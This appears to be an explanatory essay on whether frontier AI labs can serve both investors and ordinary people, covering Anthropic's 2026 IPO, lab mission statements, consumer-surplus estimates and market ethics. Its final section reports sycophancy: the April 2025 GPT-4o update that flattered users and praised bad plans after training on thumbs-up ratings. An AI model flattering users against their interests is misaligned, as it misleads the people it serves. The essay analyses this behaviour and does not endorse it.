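# Whether investors' profits and benefits to ordinary people are compatible in frontier AI

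## What the question asks and what the labs have promised

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab. All three say their mission is to benefit humanity, but they also have shareholders who want a return (in Google DeepMind's case, through its parent company, Alphabet). People disagree about whether one company can serve both humanity and its shareholders, and the disagreement has grown with the amount of money at stake.

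Those sums became clear in November 2026, when Anthropic held its initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. It priced the shares at $83, above the range it had first proposed. That valued the company at roughly $1.5 trillion, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). The first 980 million shares raised $81.3 billion, beating the previous record of $75 billion, which the rocket company SpaceX had initially raised in June. The banks running the sale then used their option to buy another 147 million shares. In its closing announcement, Anthropic (2026) put the offering at $93.5 billion. About $2 billion of that went to existing shareholders who sold shares, and the rest went to the company. Seven chip and cloud-computing companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion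 of stock privately at the same price.

The shares began trading on 19 November, opening at $111.50 and closing at $97.17, about 17% above the offering price. ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) put the company's market value at the close at roughly $1.75 trillion. Bhuiyan (2026) gave a lower figure in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*. The gap probably comes from the share count, since the closing price gives $1.75 trillion if one includes shares that the company has promised but not yet issued.

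Investor gains are the returns to shareholders, from profit or from a higher share price. Someone who buys a share in a bakery chain for $10, collects 50 cents in dividends and sells for $12 has gained $2.50. By the close of Anthropic's first day of trading, the buyers of those 980 million shares had together gained almost $14 billion on paper. The term also covers gains to founders and staff who hold shares. Anthropic's seven co-founders say they plan to give away 80% of their equity. That pledge was worth $112 billion at the IPO price, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026), which implies that they held about $140 billion between them.

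Ordinary people here are the users, workers and members of the public who own little or no stock in the labs, such as a teacher who drafts lesson plans with Claude or a translator whose clients now use it instead. The line between them and investors is not perfectly sharp. Revell (2026) reported in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* that Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the IPO shares for retail investors, meaning individuals who buy for themselves. But ten shares cost $830 at the offering price and had gained $142 by the close. That is small compared with how much AI might improve or worsen the same person's wages or medical care.

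### The missions

Anthropic gives its purpose as "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity" on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public benefit. The glasses retailer Warby Parker is also a PBC. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, points out that few PBCs are publicly listed, and those that are listed are all much smaller than Anthropic or OpenAI, whose business is now a PBC too.

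OpenAI's mission is "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, loosely, AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do. OpenAI's charter goes further: "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary duty is a duty to act in someone else's interest, such as a trustee's duty to a child whose inheritance they manage. Google DeepMind's version is "to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity". *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) presents the three statements together and takes Google DeepMind's from the lab's website. The lab's parent company, Alphabet, is a conventional for-profit corporation. So the three promises sound alike but do not have the same legal standing.

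The promises have also changed. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab that meant to work "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", a phrase quoted in Chicago Booth's *Profit or Purpose?*. In *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) tracked the wording through the nonprofit's yearly tax filings. In the 2024 filing, OpenAI kept little except the sentence about AGI benefiting all of humanity, and cut the references to safety and the phrase about financial return. Alnoor Ebrahim of Tufts University, writing in Claims Journal (2026), reads the cuts as an explicit signal that OpenAI now ranks profit above the safety of its products, though he grants that the company still discusses safety when it explains the mission on its website.

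That reading relies heavily on a tax form. The deletion about financial return is harder to dismiss, because by then OpenAI did need to generate one. Anthropic has also revised its text, though with less at stake. In a second search, Willison (2026) found that its 2021 certificate of incorporation included the phrase "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", and later certificates adopted new wording.

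None of the three missions mentions investors. Profit is measured in dollars every quarter, but none of the missions includes a measure that outsiders could use to tell whether the lab is succeeding. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that people inside the Silicon Valley "bubble" might not even ask the right questions about how to measure public benefit.

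### The argument that both can gain

The labs and their backers seldom set out the case for compatibility in full. Put together from what they have said, it runs like this:

1. People and businesses pay for AI products because the products are worth more to them than the price.
2. Building and running the models takes far more money than donors will give. Investors will supply it if they expect a return.
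3. Sales of the products, or the prospect of sales, provide that return.
4. Users keep whatever value they did not pay for, and other people may benefit from what users do with the products or from what shareholders give away.
5. Therefore investors and ordinary people can both gain from the same company.

Economists call the value that users keep "consumer surplus", which is the most a buyer would have paid for something minus the price paid. If a locked-out tenant would pay a locksmith up to $200 but pays $120, the tenant's surplus is $80. The locksmith also makes money, so both gain. Premises 1 and 4 apply the same idea to a chatbot subscription.

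The labs can support premise 2 by pointing to the cost of compute, the computing power on which models train and run. In a letter to employees that OpenAI published about its restructuring, chief executive Sam Altman recalled that the founders could not have imagined needing "hundreds of billions of dollars of compute". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said at an event written up by the OpenAI Forum that access to compute was the biggest bottleneck in advancing AI, and that the new structure would make it easier to raise the money. Anthropic's position is similar. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the filing by a writer who covers AI, puts the company's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. That is more than six times what it has just raised in the largest IPO ever.

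Premise 3 is still partly a forecast. According to the filing figures Lévesque cites, Anthropic had $33.2 billion of revenue and an operating loss of $1.26 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Its headline loss was $104 billion, according to Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, but much of that came from a one-off charge. Mowshowitz, who considers the company profitable based on its cash flow, explains that its rising value had forced it to revalue notes it had issued to investors. Most of what Anthropic's investors have gained so far therefore depends on what other investors expect the company to earn later. This does not refute the argument, but it means the $1.5 trillion does not measure how much good the products have done.

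The labs rely heavily on the part of Premise 4 that concerns charity. OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* states it most plainly: the better the company does, the more the nonprofit's shareholding is worth, and the more the nonprofit can spend on philanthropy. Anthropic is putting 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, and Inquisitr, citing TechCrunch, reports that the fund, staff pledges and company matches could together provide $156 billion for philanthropy. Most of this money has only been promised, and its value rises and falls with the share price.

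Investors have made the argument in softer terms. Khosla Ventures, Y Combinator and Coatue signed *Build AI for a Better Future*, an open letter from the venture capital firm SV Angel, as did OpenAI, Google and Meta. The signatories say the purpose of AI is for people to thrive much more than before, and they list tutoring, translation and medical diagnosis among the benefits. They also accept a responsibility to mitigate the risks, but they do not say what they would do if mitigation cost their funds money.

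The premises also leave out anyone who is not a party to the sale. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on these people, such as the noise a family hears from the bar downstairs or the pleasure neighbours take in someone else's front garden. Anthropic tells prospective shareholders that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that the company still writes about danger almost entirely from the shareholder's side, and wants AI companies to publish a second prospectus about the risks to everyone else. His objection does not refute the conclusion that investors and ordinary people "can" both gain, but it does show how weak that conclusion is.

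### Three readings of "compatible"

People who call profit and public benefit compatible may mean that investors and the public can both gain (coexistence), that what raises one side's gains usually raises the other's (correlation), or that the public's interest prevails when the two conflict (priority).

"Not mutually exclusive" means only that two things can both happen, so a single case in which both do is enough to prove it. Smoking and living to ninety are not mutually exclusive, for example, but that is not a reason to smoke.

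Investors and the public can both gain from a lab's products and still be better served by different decisions. Suppose a lab can release a product in version A, which would earn its investors $10 billion and be worth $4 billion to the public, or in version B, which would earn $8 billion and be worth $9 billion. Both groups would gain more from either version than from no release, so coexistence holds whichever the lab picks. But the investors want A, and the public would be better off with B. A company could face such a choice every week and still truthfully say that its investors and users were both gaining.

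People disagree about the other two, but hardly anyone disputes coexistence, at least where the product is useful and does little harm to outsiders.

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) reports that Anthropic's founders believe safety and social benefit "go hand in hand with profits and commercial success". They argue that a company can lead on safety only if it also leads in technology and sales. This argument about influence gives a lab a reason to want revenue in general, but it does not show that the more profitable of two particular decisions is the safer one. Even if profit and public benefit usually align, they might do so in a thousand small choices and conflict in one very large one.

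The claim that profit and public benefit are correlated has critics concerned for the public and critics concerned for investors. The Flaw's *Fiduciary Duties, Public Benefit, and Profits* asks how OpenAI went from treating shareholder profit as a threat to its mission to treating it as part of the solution, and compares the company to a committed vegan who decides that he can do just as much good while eating steak. On the investors' side, Fried (2026) argues in *OpenAI and Anthropic Put Prophets Before Profits* that directors with a mission may sacrifice shareholders' money without it being clear that humanity gets anything in return. His point is useful to both camps because money withheld from shareholders does not automatically reach the public.

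Investors' behaviour gives only a faint hint of whether they expect the public benefit to reduce their returns. Before the sale, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that Anthropic's status as a PBC might lead some investors to discount the stock. They would have no reason to do so if they expected the public benefit never to cost them anything. The shares then sold above their proposed range and rose, so investors did not avoid the stock in general, but nobody can observe what shares in an otherwise identical company without the public purpose would have sold for.

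Priority is the most demanding of the three, and Altman has claimed it outright. *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price* (Dina, 2026) reports an interview in which he said he believes the mission and strong returns are compatible, and that the mission wins if they are ever in tension. Asked what happens if the stock then drops, he answered: "Then it falls. Maybe it falls a lot, I don't know." He added that OpenAI is ready to grow its revenue more slowly than it could. The cover of Anthropic's filing commits the company only to "balance" shareholders' money, the interests of people whom its conduct affects, and the public benefit, which is weaker than a promise that one side wins. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic wanted to claim a big mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company, and so played down both the danger and its own willingness to make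 real sacrifices for safety. If he is right, the filing understates the company's commitment because of who was going to read it. Google DeepMind's one-line mission does not address the matter.

Lévesque, who compared the three companies' structures and conduct for the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, thinks the question already has an answer. She writes that the labs all started from the view that AI matters too much to leave to purely corporate incentives, but all end up "resolving any tensions in favor of financial interest". Kreps thinks the real test is still to come, if and when public benefit becomes costly. Ann Lipton, a law professor at the University of Colorado, doubts that outsiders will have much say when it does. She told The Verge that power over Anthropic lies with its founders and a trust that elects some of its directors, and that people either trust them to weigh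 society's interests properly or don't (repeated in Tangermann, 2026, *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company*). Altman's promise is even further from being tested, because OpenAI does not plan to list its shares until 2027 and so has no public share price to sacrifice.

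## How a sale can benefit investors and users at once

People usually buy something because they would rather have it than the money. Adam Smith used this fact in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) to explain how strangers come to serve each other's needs. In the chapter *Of the Principle which gives Occasion to the Division of Labour*, he wrote that in every bargain, each side offers what the other wants in return for what it wants itself. Butchers, brewers and bakers provide our dinner out of "regard to their own interest", and we would be unwise to rely on their kindness. By the same reasoning, the people who run an AI lab could care only about money and still make things that improve their customers' lives.

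Nearly two centuries later, the economist Milton Friedman turned the point into a rule for managers, arguing in *A Friedman doctrine* (1970) that the only social responsibility of business is to increase its profits. In an ideal free market nobody can force anyone to trade, so "all parties to such cooperation benefit or they need not participate". A manager who gives up profit for a social cause is spending other people's money, which Friedman likened to imposing a tax. But he said managers must respect the law and ethical custom, and companies must compete openly and "without deception or fraud". He also accepted that people can set up a corporation for a purpose other than profit, such as running a hospital, and that its managers should then serve that purpose.

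Smith and Friedman give a reason to treat profit as a sign that a company has created value. Suppose an accountant pays $20 for a month of a chatbot, and the chips, electricity and staff behind it cost the lab $12. She must have expected at least $20 worth of help. Other companies would have paid roughly $12 for the same resources, so that figure approximates the value of what they could have produced elsewhere. The lab's $8 profit is therefore a minimum estimate of the value the sale created. It leaves out her consumer surplus, which is whatever the help was worth to her beyond the $20 she paid.

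The inference fails if the accountant misjudged the product, or if the sale harmed someone outside it. Even when the inference holds, it does not show whether a different price would have done more good.

### The price that suits investors

Imagine a chatbot with 100 possible subscribers, each of whom values it differently. At a monthly price of P dollars, the number who subscribe is Q = 100 − P, so 50 people subscribe at $50 and 80 at $20. If the lab has no costs, its profit is P × Q, or P × (100 − P), which is highest when P is 50. On a graph, the subscribers' consumer surplus is a triangle with an area of ½ × Q × (100 − P).

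| Price | Subscribers | Profit | Consumer surplus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 50 | $2,500 | $1,250 | $3,750 |
| $20 | 80 | $1,600 | $3,200 | $4,800 |
| $0 | 100 | $0 | $5,000 | $5,000 |

Investors and users are both better off with the chatbot than without it at either $50 or $20, but investors prefer the higher price and users prefer the lower one. Cutting the price from $50 to $20 saves the original 50 subscribers $30 each, or $1,500, at the investors' expense. It also brings in 30 new subscribers, who pay $600 between them and get $450 of surplus. Investors end up $900 worse off and users $1,950 better off.

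Friedman would say that a manager who made this cut out of kindness had spent $900 of the shareholders' money, and that shareholders who want to help users can donate their own. But the price cut gives users more than twice what they would gain from a $900 donation, because it also benefits people who would not have bought the product at the higher price. So a shareholder who cared about users might prefer the cheaper product to receiving a larger dividend and donating more.

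Real labs have enormous costs, so a free chatbot is not automatically best for users. Suppose that training the chatbot costs $2,000 a month, including the return that investors could have earned elsewhere. At a price of $20, the lab loses $400 a month, so no investor who expected that price would fund it. At $50, it makes $500. It breaks even at about $27.64, where users get a surplus of roughly $2,618. Users therefore need investors to earn enough to make the chatbot worth building, but not the most they could. The labs' argument that they must offer a return to raise money supports a price of $27.64 much better than one of $50.

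### Falling prices and free access

Competition can push prices down even if managers aren't trying to help users. If one lab charges $50 for a chatbot and a rival offers an equally good one for $40, the first lab has to cut its price or lose customers.

The price of a given level of AI performance has fallen very fast. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies AI progress, tracked the price of reaching given scores on six benchmarks over three years. The price of matching GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, on a set of PhD-level science questions fell by a factor of 40 per year. For other benchmarks and scores, the factor ranged from 9 to 900. The fastest falls came in the final year of the data, so Epoch AI was less sure that they would last.

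In *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, Epoch AI takes the falling prices as a sign of more competition and large efficiency gains. It also found that models running on a consumer graphics card catch up with the frontier within a year. This limits what a lab can charge for last year's abilities, since some customers could run a similar model on their own computer.

But these figures are for a fixed level of performance. Newer models often do much more computation for each answer, so someone who always wants the best model may not see their bill fall. Lower prices also do not necessarily mean thinner margins. If a lab's costs fall by a factor of 40, it can cut its prices by a factor of 30 and keep a larger share of each sale. Both the lab and its users would benefit, but the price figures alone do not show how much of the gain users have received.

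Most users pay nothing; in a US survey from March 2026, described below, about three in four had no paid subscription. Free access resembles the bottom row of the table, where users get all the value and investors get none from the sale itself. Investors may tolerate this because they expect some free users to subscribe later, or because the lab can sell advertising, which gives it reason to build a different kind of product. They may also hope that rivals run out of money first.

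Smith saw the danger in that last hope. In a passage quoted by FEE, a free-market think tank, he wrote that dealers always want "to widen the market and to narrow the competition". He thought the public often benefits from a wider market but never from narrower competition. A free chatbot widens the market today, but if it drives out competitors, the company offering it can later raise the price back towards $50.

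### Putting a dollar figure on what users keep

Avinash Collis of Carnegie Mellon University and Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford University have tried to measure consumer surplus from generative AI directly. Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes their early estimate from the *Wall Street Journal* that Americans got about $97 billion of surplus in 2024, while OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google took in roughly $7 billion of US revenue from generative AI. The blog post *Accounting for free goods in GDP* (2025) quotes the calculation behind the estimate. The average user wanted $98 to go without AI for a month, so Collis and Brynjolfsson multiplied $98 by 82 million users and 12 months. The result is about 0.33% of US GDP, lower than the blogger expected.

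The date of the $98 figure is a little unclear. Slides by Collis describe a survey of 2,000 users at the end of 2024, but *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) gives $98 as the result for July 2025 and mentions only one earlier survey, which had 502 respondents. The median respondent in that earlier survey would have given up AI for a month in exchange for 52 cents.

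According to the 2026 paper, the researchers asked each AI user whether they would give up all AI tools for one month, starting the next morning, in return for a single sum picked at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. They used the share who accepted each amount to estimate a demand curve much like the one in the example above, and the area under it gave the average value per user. They had 1,491 usable responses in July 2025 and 1,908 in March 2026, from samples that matched the US adult population by age, gender and ethnicity.

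| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean value per user per month | $98.00 | $124.50 |
| Median value per user per month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| US adult users | 98.8 million | 115.3 million |
| Consumer surplus per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

The paper also gives the 2025 median as $2.27 in places, but either figure is far below the mean. In *What is generative AI worth?*, a web page that updates the results, Nguyen puts the surplus at $183 billion for July 2026. All of the growth since March came from new users, as the average value per user fell slightly.

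The annual surplus of $172 billion is based on the mean, which is the correct number for a total, but most of it comes from a minority of users who value AI very highly. Half of all users would have given up AI for a month for about the price of a sandwich and a coffee. If every user had valued AI at the March 2026 median, the annual surplus would have been about $16 billion.

The answers were also hypothetical, since nobody had to hand over their password. People may name one figure in an online survey and accept another when offered cash. However, 12% of respondents refused even $500, and the researchers counted no value above that amount, so the true mean could be higher. They also point out that losing AI for a year might harm someone more than twelve times as much as losing it for a month.

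Another problem is that the respondents imagined losing every AI tool at once, so their answers measure the value of generative AI as a whole. A user asked to give up only ChatGPT could switch to Gemini or Claude, and might accept a few dollars to do so. No single lab can therefore take credit for much of the $172 billion. Each respondent also imagined losing AI while everyone else kept it. A student might refuse $100 mainly because her classmates would still have AI, and in that case taking it away from the whole class would hurt her much less than her answer suggests.

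Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare the surplus with an estimated $14.2 billion in worldwide consumer revenue in 2025 and conclude that users get most of the gains. That is probably right for people who chat with a free model at home. But the $14.2 billion excludes revenue from business customers, and nearly half of the respondents used AI for work. Anthropic alone had $33.2 billion in revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The researchers also say they did not account for effects such as digital addiction, lost expertise or faster scientific discovery, so $172 billion is not the net benefit of AI to the country.

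### Why dollars undercount benefits to the poor

All these estimates measure benefits by what people would pay or accept, which depends on how much money they have. Suppose a cleaner who earns $20,000 a year would pay at most $10 a month for a chatbot that explains official letters, and a lawyer who earns $100,000 a year would pay at most $50 a month for one that drafts contracts. Measured in dollars, the lawyer's benefit is five times as large, but both would give up the same share of their income. Economists often assume that well-being rises with the logarithm of income, so an extra dollar matters five times as much to someone with a fifth of the income. On that assumption, the cleaner and the lawyer benefit equally.

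Someone with no money to spare may be unable to pay for a chatbot, however much it would help them, and so would not appear in the demand curve. Asking how much compensation people would accept to go without it avoids this problem, because nobody has to pay. But the answers are still biased, since a person who is behind on the rent may take $20 that a richer person with the same need for AI would turn down. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found only a weak link between income and how much people value AI. If rich and poor users name similar sums, the poor users are probably gaining more in well-being, and the $172 billion understates their share.

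Customers' incomes also affect what labs build. A lab that can make only one of those two chatbots will earn up to five times as much per customer from the lawyer's, even if the cleaner's would do just as much good. Profit is a useful sign of value only when customers have similar incomes.

Free access helps with this, because a cleaner and a lawyer both pay nothing for a free chatbot. Collis reports in his slides that digital goods reduce welfare inequality between countries. That finding concerns digital goods in general, but it lends some support to the labs' claim that cheap AI could help poor people most. That benefit depends on the labs continuing to offer good free versions.

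### What users gain at work

Researchers can also test whether AI helps people without asking them to put a price on it. Noy and Zhang (2023) found that writers with access to ChatGPT worked faster and produced better text. Peng and colleagues (2023) found that programmers with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, finished their tasks almost 56% faster. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) found that AI made call-centre operators 14% more productive.

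These results are harder to dismiss than survey answers because the researchers observed what people did. The studies used much weaker models than today's, so the gains may well be larger now. But they cover only particular tasks, and someone who writes a press release faster will not necessarily run a department better.

They also measure output rather than what the worker gains. A freelance writer who charges by the article can finish early and take the afternoon off. A call-centre operator on an hourly wage may have to answer more calls instead, so that the benefit goes to the employer or to callers who spend less time on hold. Friedman's guarantee that everyone in a voluntary deal benefits does not cover the operator, because the employer bought the software, perhaps without giving the operator a say.

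### How much innovators usually keep

Generative AI has been on sale for only a few years, but economists have long studied older technologies. In 2004 the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators received about 2.2% of the value of innovation in US businesses outside farming after the Second World War, according to *Who Gains from Innovation?*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research.

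Nordhaus studied profits above the normal return for investment and risk, which he called Schumpeterian profits after the economist Joseph Schumpeter. When a company finds a cheaper way to make something, it can keep the saving as extra profit or pass it on through lower prices. Nordhaus estimated that innovators keep about 7% of the saving in the first year, and that this extra profit then shrinks by 20% a year as patents expire and competitors copy or improve on the idea. If an invention saves the economy $100 million a year, the inventor makes an extra $7 million in the first year, $5.6 million in the second and less than $1 million in the tenth. The saving can last much longer, and almost all of it goes to other people.

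There are some reasons to expect the public to get a high share of the value of AI, though it may not be 98%. Nordhaus thought that innovators kept an even smaller share in the computer and internet industries, because imitators were quick and information is expensive to produce but cheap to copy. Epoch AI's finding that small models catch up within a year fits that pattern.

But 2.2% is an average across the whole economy over half a century. The NBER summary contrasts weather forecasting, where the knowledge is public and producers cannot keep the gains, with pharmaceuticals, where strong patents let them keep a large fraction. New competitors could also easily enter the markets of the internet companies Nordhaus discussed, whereas few could match Anthropic's $800 billion of compute commitments. If only two or three companies can afford to build the best models, they may keep far more than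 2.2% of the value. Even if they do not, ordinary people will not get all the rest, because many buyers are businesses with their own shareholders.

Anthropic's share price gives a rough idea of what its investors expect. If the company kept 2.2% of the value it created as profit, and its $1.5 trillion IPO valuation came entirely from those profits, its models would have to create about $68 trillion of value. That is more than twice what the US economy produces in a year. The valuation also includes ordinary returns on capital, so $68 trillion is an overestimate. Still, investors must expect AI to be extraordinarily valuable or expect Anthropic to keep an unusually large share, unless they have paid too much.

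Nordhaus suspected that investors in the dot-com boom expected companies to keep too much of the value they created. The value of "new economy" companies rose by about $6 trillion between 1995 and 2000, which would have made sense if they could keep 90% of the value they created. His estimates justified a rise of only $400 billion. People could still use the internet after the shares crashed, so a technology can greatly benefit its users even when its investors lose heavily.

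### Heath's conditions for a fair profit

Friedman told companies to stay within the rules of the game but wrote little about what the rules should be. The philosopher Joseph Heath tried to derive them from a theorem in economics. It states that under certain ideal conditions, buyers and sellers who pursue their own interests will reach a Pareto-efficient outcome, in which nobody can become better off without someone else becoming worse off. The conditions include full information, no externalities and no company with enough market power to set prices. Heath argued that society lets companies pursue profit because of this result. A company that makes its money by exploiting a market failure, meaning a breach of these conditions, undermines the reason for letting it seek profit.

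The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of Heath's 2014 book *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* lists seven of his rules. Heath thought Friedman went wrong by considering only a few of the conditions for an efficient market. The examples in the right-hand column apply Heath's rules to AI.

| Heath's rule | What it could mean for a frontier AI lab |
|---|---|
| Minimise negative externalities | Prevent or pay for harm to people who never bought the model, such as victims of AI-assisted fraud |
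| Reduce information asymmetries | Tell customers how often the model makes mistakes, and on what kinds of task |
| Do not exploit the diffusion of ownership | Do not enrich executives at the expense of small shareholders who are too scattered to object |
| Do not erect barriers to entry | Do not sign deals whose purpose is to keep chips away from rivals |
| Do not oppose regulation that corrects market failures | Do not lobby against a useful safety law because it would cost money |
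| Do not seek tariffs or other protection | Do not ask the government to block cheaper foreign models just to protect sales |
| Do not behave opportunistically | Do not wait until a hospital depends on the model and then triple the price |

The labs do best on competition. Prices have fallen quickly, and many people can switch between chatbots in a minute. The high cost of compute keeps newcomers out, but the labs did not create that barrier. However, Google competes with Anthropic and also bought some of its stock at the time of the IPO. That breaks none of Heath's rules by itself, but a company that owns part of its rival has less to gain from beating it.

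It is harder to show that a sale benefits the buyer when the product is information. The argument that the accountant gained from her $20 chatbot assumed that she could judge what she was buying. She can judge a loaf of bread by eating it, but someone who asks a chatbot about chest pain often cannot tell whether the answer is right, which is why they asked. They might happily pay for years for a product that gives them bad advice.

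The labs seem weakest on externalities, because the catastrophic risks described in Anthropic's own filing would fall on all of humanity, and most people are not party to its sales. On Heath's view, a lab could not defend profits from a dangerous model by pointing out that its customers liked it. It would first have to reduce the danger or bear the cost.

Some of the rules can also conflict. A law that required expensive tests before a lab could release a model might reduce risks to outsiders and also shut out small competitors. A large lab that supported the law could be following Heath's rule on externalities or breaking his rule on barriers to entry, and people outside the lab would struggle to tell which.

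The reviewer also asks why a company would follow Heath's rules when it could legally make more money by breaking them. Heath compares the rules to sportsmanship, in which a footballer should try hard to win but not cheat. This comparison describes good conduct but doesn't explain why anyone would stick to it with billions of dollars at stake.

Endörfer and Larue (2022), in *What's the Point of Efficiency?*, argue that even perfect compliance would not prevent serious harm. They imagine Ann, who grows red apples and has no savings. Blue apples come into fashion, the price of red apples collapses, and Ann starves while her competitor Bob prospers. Nobody has cheated and no market has failed, because the outcomes before and after are both efficient. A translator who loses her clients to a chatbot could be in Ann's position. Heath replies that competition as a whole does enough good to outweigh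 such harms, and that governments can redistribute the gains. Endörfer and Larue object that redistribution takes from some to give to others, so defenders of markets can no longer claim that markets benefit everyone.

They also doubt that anyone could follow the rules in a real market. Nobody knows which deals a perfectly competitive market would produce, so managers can't limit themselves to those deals. A rule that only requires deals to benefit both sides is too weak. Both sides gain from every sale of the chatbot at $50, so the lab satisfies it, even though the lab has used its market power to price out 30 people who would have paid $20.

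As a compromise, Endörfer and Larue suggest that companies should make deals that benefit both sides, should not discriminate on grounds such as race or sex, and should not exploit market failures when they can foresee that doing so will cause serious harm. A lab could meet that standard without working out the ideal price of a chatbot, but it would have to look for serious harm to its users and to outsiders, and give up the profits that depend on that harm.

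## When the product that earns more serves its users less well

The accountant who paid $20 for a chatbot gained from the deal because she could tell whether it helped her. People also ask chatbots questions whose answers they can't easily check, such as whether they were right to stop speaking to a brother. They still know whether they liked the answer, which is much easier for a company to measure than whether it helped them.

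Engagement is how often and how long people use a product. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter or agree with its user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. A lab that pursues engagement can end up with a sycophantic model even if nobody there wants one.

### How a lab comes to pick the worse version

After a model has learned from a large body of text, the lab trains it further by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, the lab scores them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists some of the company's scoring criteria, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. If the lab gives more weight to what users like, the model will learn to produce whatever they like, which includes flattery as well as clarity and accuracy.

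The lab then chooses between several versions of the model. It runs an A/B test, giving a promising version to a small group of users and comparing their behaviour with everyone else's. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two answers people prefer, and how they use the product. The winning version goes to everybody and becomes the starting point for the next update, so a slight bias towards flattery can build up over several rounds.

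These are sensible things to measure, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and people abandon a chatbot that keeps making mistakes. But if two versions are about equally competent, the more pleasant one will probably score higher.

Suppose a lab has two versions of a chatbot, Candid and Warm, and tests each on 1,000 people who want advice about a quarrel. Candid tells people when they seem to be at fault and suggests how to apologise, while Warm takes their side.

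| | Candid | Warm |
|---|---|---|
| Users who give a thumbs-up | 700 | 800 |
| Users who return the next month | 600 | 700 |
| Revenue, at $10 per returning user | $6,000 | $7,000 |
| Average net benefit per user over a year | $15 | $9 |
| Total net benefit to users | $15,000 | $9,000 |

Warm does better on everything the lab measures. Investors get $1,000 more from it, but users get $6,000 less. Both groups are still better off with Warm than with no chatbot, so their gains coexist in the weak sense.

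If users knew what the bottom row shows, they could pay the lab an extra $2,000 to keep Candid, and everyone would be better off. They don't know, because when a friendship fades over six months, nothing shows them that the chatbot was to blame. The table also doesn't count the harm to the friends who never got an apology.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described in unusual detail how it once released a version like Warm. The fullest outside account is *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

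Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told reporters that OpenAI hired an audience measurement company in early 2023 to track how often people used the product. Some colleagues objected, because until then they had judged their work by whether it impressed people. By April 2025, the share of users who came back each day or week had become an important measure.

That month OpenAI was preparing an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the chatbot's memory and more recent data. Each change had looked good by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

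The automated tests and A/B tests generally looked good. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the answers of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt off because it pushed too hard to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. In OpenAI's milder account, its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but some said the model "felt" slightly off.

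OpenAI released HH without a sycophancy test, even though its published guidelines for its models already discouraged the behaviour and Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. OpenAI therefore had to weigh good numbers against the impressions of a few experts, and it gave the numbers more weight.

HH reached all users on Friday, 25 April, and many mocked it almost at once. One joked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and the chatbot answered that the plan had potential. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday. It later called the release "the wrong call" and, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

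The episode closely resembles the Candid and Warm example, except that nobody at OpenAI could see the bottom row of the table. Managers seem to have taken users' approval of HH as evidence that it was good for users, a mistake that is easier to make when approval is also good for business. The evidence does not show that they knew HH was bad for users and released it for the money.

Defenders of compatibility can reply that flattery damaged OpenAI's reputation and the company reversed course within three days. But the version it restored, GG, was also sycophantic. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not go back further because it would have lost GG's improvements in maths, science and coding.

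So the threat to its reputation led OpenAI to remove flattery that users found ridiculous, but did much less to curb flattery they enjoyed. GG became the default again for hundreds of millions of people.

### What reporters found and what families allege

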